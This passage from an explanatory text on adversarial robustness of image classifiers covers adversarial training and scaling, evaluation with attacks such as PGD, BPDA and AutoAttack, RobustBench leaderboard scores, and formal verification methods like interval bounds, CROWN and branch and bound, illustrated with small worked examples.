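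A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and for which a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one. The paper argues that these two facts do not imply that training can also find the robust one.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that some tasks require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, while Yang and colleagues prove that tasks with separated classes do not. Neither result shows whether CIFAR-10 requires this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that Yang and colleagues' result does not refute: even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when training stops them from using those features. *Trustworthy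 AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a similar explanation for robustness to changed environments, where accuracy often depends on shortcuts that work only in the original environment.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy seen in practice to the training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

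### More data, larger networks and a predicted ceiling

If overfitting causes much of the loss, more training images should reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with images from generative models. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images, and used generators of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

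L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the main version of the law, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula predicted the results well for two generators the researchers left out of the fit.

The law showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on, and a network with less than a third as many weights then did about 1 point better with the same amount of computation. The best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy. But the law predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Training the best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while matching people would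 take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

This extrapolation covers almost nine orders of magnitude and is based on one family of networks, one dataset and one way of training. It is good evidence that scaling up this method will not solve the problem with a reasonable amount of compute, but weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed.

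To find out what might cause a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the three people later classified the originals. The people's accuracy was about 25 points lower on the altered versions. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the altered picture clearly showed an object of another class.

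If people would correctly label every altered image that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but there were only three raters, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than the raters, so the figure does not measure how robust people are. The more important result is that changes within the ball sometimes make the original label wrong. Excluding the images where this happens raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, but the network still fails on many images that people can recognise.

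This also weakens the argument from separation. A change of eight grey levels per value can make a small picture look like another class, even if existing photographs of different classes differ by at least 54 levels in at least one value. The distance between existing photographs therefore does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball around each one.

Wu, Song and colleagues improved on these scores in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025) with another kind of network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Their largest one reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous leader, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100,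 which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack was just 44.1%.

In their experiments, a medium-sized transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine-tenths of the training images came from a generator, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Increasing the TRADES weight from 3 to 6, by contrast, lowered both accuracies slightly. Much of the apparent conflict between clean accuracy and robustness thus came from having too little data. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose network was far less robust on new images than on its training images. The best robust network now has slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison in 2017, but it is still less accurate than the best ordinary networks, which now classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images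 correctly.

### Whether adversarial training helps with noise, blur and fog

Fog and most other natural perturbations lie outside the norm ball, so only experiments can show whether adversarial training helps with them. Early results conflicted. Ford and colleagues reported an improvement on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits also fell.

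Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, attributed much of the disagreement to the training radius. Earlier studies had used published networks trained at the usual radius. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 had 74.6% accuracy after ordinary training and 73.8% after adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, but 82.7% with a radius of 1/255. A large radius lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The results below use the best radius for each method, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

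| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain is considerable on CIFAR-10 but less than a point on ImageNet-100. Even on CIFAR-10, a model can achieve it without meeting the worst-case standard. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the training images, accuracy on corrupted images reached 85.0%, although the comparison favours this method because the test also includes noise.

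The effect also depends on the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 radius improved average performance on noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. But performance fell on fog and contrast, the same two corruptions on which Ford and colleagues had found losses.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains this pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that vary gradually across the picture to fast ones that vary from pixel to pixel. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to changes in the fast waves but more sensitive to changes in the slowest ones. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the slow waves. Training on Gaussian noise has the same side effect, so preparing for the worst case is not the only cause of the losses.

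Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared training on adversarial and natural perturbations on five datasets. They adjusted an adversarial attack and six natural perturbations so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on naturally perturbed images. Training on elastic distortions, wave-like distortions or partly covered images improved accuracy under both natural and adversarial perturbations. However, an attack that lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points is very weak. In tests by Yang and colleagues, PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 radius reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The results from Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders therefore do not show that training on natural perturbations can replace adversarial training.

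## Testing robustness with attacks

Researchers compare training methods by accuracy under attack, which depends on the attack as well as the network. If an attack finds an allowed change that makes the network mislabel an image, the network is not robust at that image, and anyone can confirm the error by running it on the altered copy. An attack that finds nothing doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed a harmful change. Even a long attack tries only a tiny fraction of the images in the ball. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way round a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

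Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a given collection of attacks fails to cause an error. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because other attacks might succeed where these fail. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attack A fools it on 40 of these, and attack B fools it on 35, including 10 that A missed. Empirical robust accuracy is 50% with A alone and 55% with B alone, but 40% with both, because both attacks fail on only 40 of the correctly labeled images. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, because an attacker can choose a different method for each image. The network's true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 40%.

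### Projected gradient descent

Most tests start from projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that adversarial training also uses. With a step size of α and a correct label y, each of its steps in an ℓ∞ ball is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)) ).

Here Proj moves any value outside the ball back to its edge and keeps all values between 0 and 1. In a test, the attacker can stop as soon as the network mislabels the image. If a run fails, the attacker restarts from a new random point in the ball. The network fails on an image if any run succeeds.

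Take an image with only two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and a two-class network with a single ReLU, whose margin is

m = 0.6 − a + b − 4 · max(0, 2a + b − 1.55).

In this example, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.06, and the attack starts from the original image for brevity. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin m falls, so the goal of the attack is to lower m.

- **First step.** At (0.5, 0.5) the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.6. Raising a and lowering b reduces it, so the attack moves to (0.56, 0.44), where the margin is 0.44.
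- **Second step.** Here 2a + b is 1.56, so the ReLU is active and raising either pixel lowers the margin. The attack moves to (0.62, 0.50). The first value is now 0.12 from the original, so the projection cuts it back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the margin is −0.1, and the network mislabels the image.

The fast gradient sign method would take one step of 0.1 to (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is still 0.2. It uses only the gradient at the original image, which gives the wrong direction for b. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can correct the direction.

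The result of PGD depends heavily on its settings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a group of networks that vote on the label and are trained to disagree about the wrong classes. The developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, using attacks with ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the same networks' accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three runs per image 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. After a few repetitions, accuracy was 0%.

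### Gradient masking

PGD also fails when the gradient gives no useful direction. In gradient masking, a defence hides or distorts the gradient but does not remove the errors. Suppose the developers of the two-pixel network round each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot choose a direction. But rounding leaves (0.60, 0.50) unchanged, and the network still mislabels it.

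Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around such defences. The attacker runs the real defence, including the rounding, to compute the scores. The attacker replaces the rounding only to compute the gradient, using a smooth function that gives similar outputs, in this case one that returns its input unchanged. On the two-pixel network, this finds the same error in two steps. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

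Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the network, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The seven fell into three groups, some of which overlap:

- **Gradients that are missing or wrong.** One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at a radius of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%.
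- **Random gradients.** Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step, which brought accuracy to 0%.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned the image with a long chain of computations, through which gradients shrink or grow until they are useless. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when the attack treated the cleaning as if it changed nothing.

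Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the remaining two defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

They also listed five results that should not occur if an attack works well:

- A single gradient step causes more errors than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with full access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
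- Random sampling finds errors in the ball where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger radius does not cause more errors.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied clearly showed the third sign. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every picture contains the same grey image, so robust accuracy with ten classes cannot exceed 10%. The defence's developers reported nearly 40% at that radius and took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The reported accuracy was too high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the computed gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and strengthened the attack, which reduced the accuracy at a radius of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

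Each sign is good evidence that an attack is too weak, but the absence of all five does not show that it is strong enough. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that their list might not cover every case.

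### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Many evaluations are weak because the attack's settings were poorly chosen, not because the defence is unusual. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

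The first attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. In AutoAttack, it runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

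The second attack uses APGD with a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. Recall the cat picture with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If the developers multiply all scores by 100, every label stays the same, but softmax now gives "cat" a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, and an attack on cross-entropy stops. Croce and Hein instead divide the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

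DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture, this difference of logits ratio is −1/2 before the multiplication and −100/200 after it, so rescaling does not change it. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than for the highest loss within the ball. It sometimes succeeds on images where APGD fails. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error. It runs the network up to 5,000 times per image but uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone does not stop it.

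Results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough to test robustness. The radius is 8/255 for the first three networks and 0.031, almost the same, for the last.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Loss based on distances to class centres | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
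| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give robustness estimates within half a point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack badly overestimates robustness. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already makes on clean images.

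Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in 8. For the remaining network, the result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack with 180 restarts. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

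### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack treats every network the same way, but an attacker can study how a particular defence works and design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defences with better attacks. The table gives five of their results on CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

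| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After a better adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Networks trained to disagree (radius 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Random masking and reconstruction of the image, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixing the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one per class | 55% | 37% |

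The last three defences kept considerable accuracy, but little of it came from the new ideas. The network used for random masking reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, and the one used for the mixing defence reaches 42.5% without mixing. The detectors were also less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the largest, so the scores jump from one flat stretch to another, and the gradient is valid only within the current stretch. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself. A defence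 that blocks the attack used in training also keeps the network from learning to withstand stronger attacks.

Another of the 13 defences tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and checking how much the scores changed. It worked against standard attacks because PGD produces images with unusually high confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest change produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

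Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample, but they made the choice before knowing the results and reported every case. The 2018 study is better evidence about failure rates because it covered all the papers of one kind at one conference. In both studies, the robustness that survived the attacks came mostly from adversarial training, and the networks that did best in Croce and Hein's tests also used variants of it.

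Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace adaptive attacks, because someone can always build a defence that stops a given attack but is still not robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences they studied, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also does not apply directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

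### Rules for a sound evaluation

Most of the advice in these papers follows from the fact that a failed attack may simply be a bad one:

1. State the perturbation set and assume that the attacker knows the defence. Do not limit the attacker's computing time artificially. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the network has not become more robust.
2. Attack the complete defence, including any step that cleans the image or rejects suspicious inputs.
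3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to its goal. If several conditions must hold at once, a simple loss aimed at one wrong class often works better than a sum of many terms.
4. Run the attack until doubling the number of steps no longer causes more errors, and start from several random points.
5. If the defence uses random numbers, average the gradient over many draws at every step. Averaging the results of several failed attacks is not enough.
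6. Add attacks of a different kind, including one that uses no gradients and one that uses only the network's labels. Several close variants of PGD count as little more than one attack.
7. Increase the radius until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and investigate if it does not.
8. Combine all attacks image by image, report clean accuracy as well, and publish the code and the trained network so that others can try to break it.

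Carlini and colleagues warn that following such a list is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences did not pass them all. The last rule is probably the most useful, because it lets people with no stake in the defence look for attacks that its developers missed.

### How implementations of the same attack differ

Even a well-chosen attack can give a misleading result if its code is faulty. The benchmark *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each implementation had the same budget of forward and backward passes through the network, since some attacks use many more passes per step than others.

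Their score compares each attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. For one attack on one network, they plot accuracy against the radius and measure the area A under the curve. A strong attack makes accuracy fall quickly, so its area is small. They do the same for an imaginary attack that uses the smallest harmful change found by any implementation for each image, which gives the area A*. If ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the radius at which this combined attack brings accuracy to zero, the optimality of the attack is

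(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

For example, with ρ = 90%, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.045 and A* = 0.03, the optimality is 0.045/0.06 = 75%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%, and one that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib software library but only 26% in ART. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The benchmark also uncovered five programming errors, and many implementations returned the last altered image even if they had found a better one earlier. A developer could therefore name a respected attack, run it correctly as far as anyone can tell from the paper, and still report far too much robustness. Even a score of 100% means only that no tested implementation found a smaller change, so, as with any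 attack, a smaller one may still exist.

### Scores on RobustBench

RobustBench publishes leaderboards that use AutoAttack as the standard test. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each network by its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. On 2 April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had 99 entries, including these three:

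| Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First place, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network's score is conclusive, because the upper bound is zero and accuracy can't be negative. The leading network's score shows only that it fails on at least 26.29% of test images. First place also depends on which networks developers submit. For example, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which has a published accuracy of 75.0% under AutoAttack, was not on the list.

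Further attacks have barely changed the scores of standard adversarially trained networks. Eleven entries have results from an additional gradient attack, which lowered the AutoAttack score by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The scores of more unusual defences have been less stable. The k-winners-take-all network had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. One more run of APGD and 30 runs of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

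A more recent case changed the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their average. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the leading network from 73.71% to 75.28%. When researchers ran APGD with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same reversal occurred for two other networks:

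| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain of one to two points came from a weaker search, not a more robust network. RobustBench automatically flags AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable, but it flagged none of these. A difference of a point or two between different kinds of defence is therefore weak evidence about which is more robust.

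Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On 3 April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same radius. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy in 2020 for an adversarially trained network with 63.4% clean accuracy, at a radius of only 4/255. Its reported robust accuracy had been 33.4%.

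An upper bound from attacks can also be very close to the true robust accuracy. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its developers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under every allowed change, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But they trained the network to make such proofs easier, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading networks have no comparable lower bound on the leaderboard, so nobody can tell from these scores how many of the remaining 73.71% of images a better attack would break.

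## Proving robustness by formal verification

Where an attack searches for a harmful change, formal verification tries to prove that none exists. For a network with margin m and a norm ball of radius ε around an input x, a verifier has to show that

min m(x′) > 0, taken over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

To prove that a network is robust on an input, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on the minimum margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score across all allowed perturbations. The share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) proved 36% of a sample of MNIST digits robust for one small network, with an upper bound of 48%. The 12% of digits between these two figures may or may not be robust.

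### The three parts of a verification method

Meng and colleagues surveyed 39 works on proving robustness and described them in terms borrowed from the verification of software and hardware. They divide each method into three parts:

1. **Stating the property.** Here the property is that the label stays the same throughout a norm ball or another stated range of inputs.
2. **Reducing the network to a tractable form.** Some methods turn the question into an optimisation problem, such as finding the lowest margin. Others treat it as a reachability problem. They work out which outputs the allowed inputs can produce, and check whether any of these outputs gives a wrong label.
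3. **Reasoning about the reduced form.** The options include general-purpose solvers, interval arithmetic, linear approximation, and repeated refinement of a rough answer.

The parts are partly independent, so two tools can encode a network in the same way and then reason about it differently.

A verifier is sound if it declares an image safe only when no harmful change exists, and complete if it can prove that every safe image is safe. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that never proves anything is sound, and one that declares every image safe is complete in this sense.

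Meng and colleagues explain that developers of verifiers usually give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Early tools could take impractically long to run. As networks grew, developers more often gave up completeness, because a proof that might be false defeats the purpose of verification. DLV is an exception, since it checks a finite selection of inputs instead of the whole ball and can miss an error between them.

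The survey covers only fully connected networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, and it assumes that the verifier has access to all the weights. This assumption is a minor limitation, since developers normally verify their own networks. The restriction to fully connected networks is more serious because most image classifiers are convolutional networks or transformers, though later tools support many of these.

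### Interval bounds

A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work. Its margin is

m = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Whichever pixel is brighter, one ReLU outputs the difference between the pixels and the other outputs zero, so the margin is 0.3 − |x₁ − x₂|. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from the input (0.5, 0.5), the pixels differ by at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the network is robust within that distance. This shortcut isn't available for a large network, so a verifier has to work through the layers.

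Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit:

- Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Each difference, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
- Each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it proves neither that the network is robust at this input nor that an error exists. A margin of −0.1 would require each pixel to exceed the other by 0.2 at the same time, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic allows this case because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, even though both depend on the same pixels.

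For a general unit with constant b and weights wⱼ, whose inputs lie between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest possible value is

b + Σⱼ [ max(0, wⱼ)·lⱼ + min(0, wⱼ)·uⱼ ].

Each positive weight multiplies the lowest value of its input, and each negative weight multiplies the highest. The method is fast, but the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. Even in this tiny network, interval bounds prove robustness only for radii below 0.075, although the network is robust for all radii below 0.15.

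### Linear bounds

Linear approximation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this line is 0.5z + 0.1. The sum of the two ReLUs is therefore at most

0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

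The pixels cancel, and the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This is a proof, and here the bound is exact.

CROWN, a widely used family of methods, applies this idea to large networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a straight line. Where a larger ReLU output would lower the margin, it uses a line above the ReLU. Where a larger output would raise the margin, it uses a line below. The result is a linear function a·x′ + b that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball around x is

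a·x + b − ε‖a‖₁,

by the same calculation that gives the worst change to a linear classifier.

If a ReLU's input cannot change sign within the ball, the ReLU is linear there and the replacement is exact. The looseness comes from the unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative. For these, any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. DeepPoly chooses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the bound. Similar pairs of lines work for sigmoid and tanh.

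Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation, can give tighter bounds. The equation y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0, and the method relaxes these conditions into a problem that a standard solver can handle. According to Meng and colleagues, the running time can grow with the sixth power of the number of hidden units, so doubling that number could make the calculation take 64 times as long.

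Any sound proof of robustness is enough, so a fast verifier can run first and leave only the inputs it can't prove to a slower one. When Maleki and colleagues tested this on their MNIST network, a linear method proved 14% of the digits robust, a semidefinite method proved 22%, and the two in sequence proved 36%. The sequence took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite method alone. In principle, the semidefinite method is tighter and should have proved every digit the linear one did, but its solver failed to converge on some inputs. The network was the same in each case, so the share of digits proved robust depends on the verifier as well as the network.

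### Exact solvers

A complete verifier has to deal with the fact that each ReLU behaves in two ways. Mixed-integer linear programming represents this with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. For a constant M larger than any value that |z| can take, y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + M·d, y ≤ M·(1 − d).

When d is 0, the conditions force y = z, and when d is 1, they force y = 0. A solver then minimises the margin over the pixels and the values of d. The two-pixel network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of d values. When exactly one ReLU is active, the lowest margin is 0.1. The other two combinations are possible only when the pixels are equal, which gives a margin of 0.3. The minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust at this radius.

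With a radius of 0.2, the solver instead finds a counterexample, the input (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any pixel values satisfy both the network's equations and the condition that the margin is zero or less. If it proves that none do, the network is robust.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Meng and colleagues report that general SMT solvers could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, a specialised solver, handled about 300 by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when the search required it. It verified ten properties of networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Mixed-integer programming later handled networks with about 6,000 neurons.

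### Branch and bound

Most of the strongest verifiers now combine fast bounds with a search over cases, a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, attack the network. If the attack succeeds, the network is not robust at this input.
3. If neither step settles the question, choose an unstable ReLU and consider separately the inputs that make it active and those that make it inactive. A verifier can also split the range of a pixel instead.
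4. Repeat the procedure on each part until every part has a positive bound, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

In the two-pixel network, splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the ReLUs altogether. In the half where x₁ is larger, the margin is 0.3 − (x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same result. Linear bounds had already proved this without a split, so consider a slightly harder margin for the same two pixels and the same radius of 0.1:

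m = 0.12 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1).

The true minimum margin is 0.02, which occurs when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.1. DeepPoly's rule sets λ = 0 for the last ReLU and gives a lower bound of −0.08. The best slope, λ = 0.25, improves the bound to −0.03, which is still negative and so doesn't prove robustness. Splitting at x₁ = x₂ gives two halves. In one, both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 0.12. In the other, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, and a slope of 0.5 for the last ReLU gives a bound of 0.02. The margin is positive in both halves, so a single split completes the proof.

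In the worst case, every split doubles the number of parts. In practice, a good bound settles many parts early, and graphics processors can compute bounds for many parts at once. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes how the leading tools have converged on this design, which computes fast linear bounds within a search over ReLU cases.

### Why exact verification is hard

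Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. This means that a method that was always exact and always fast would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that researchers consider intractable. One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". We can turn any such list into a robustness question:

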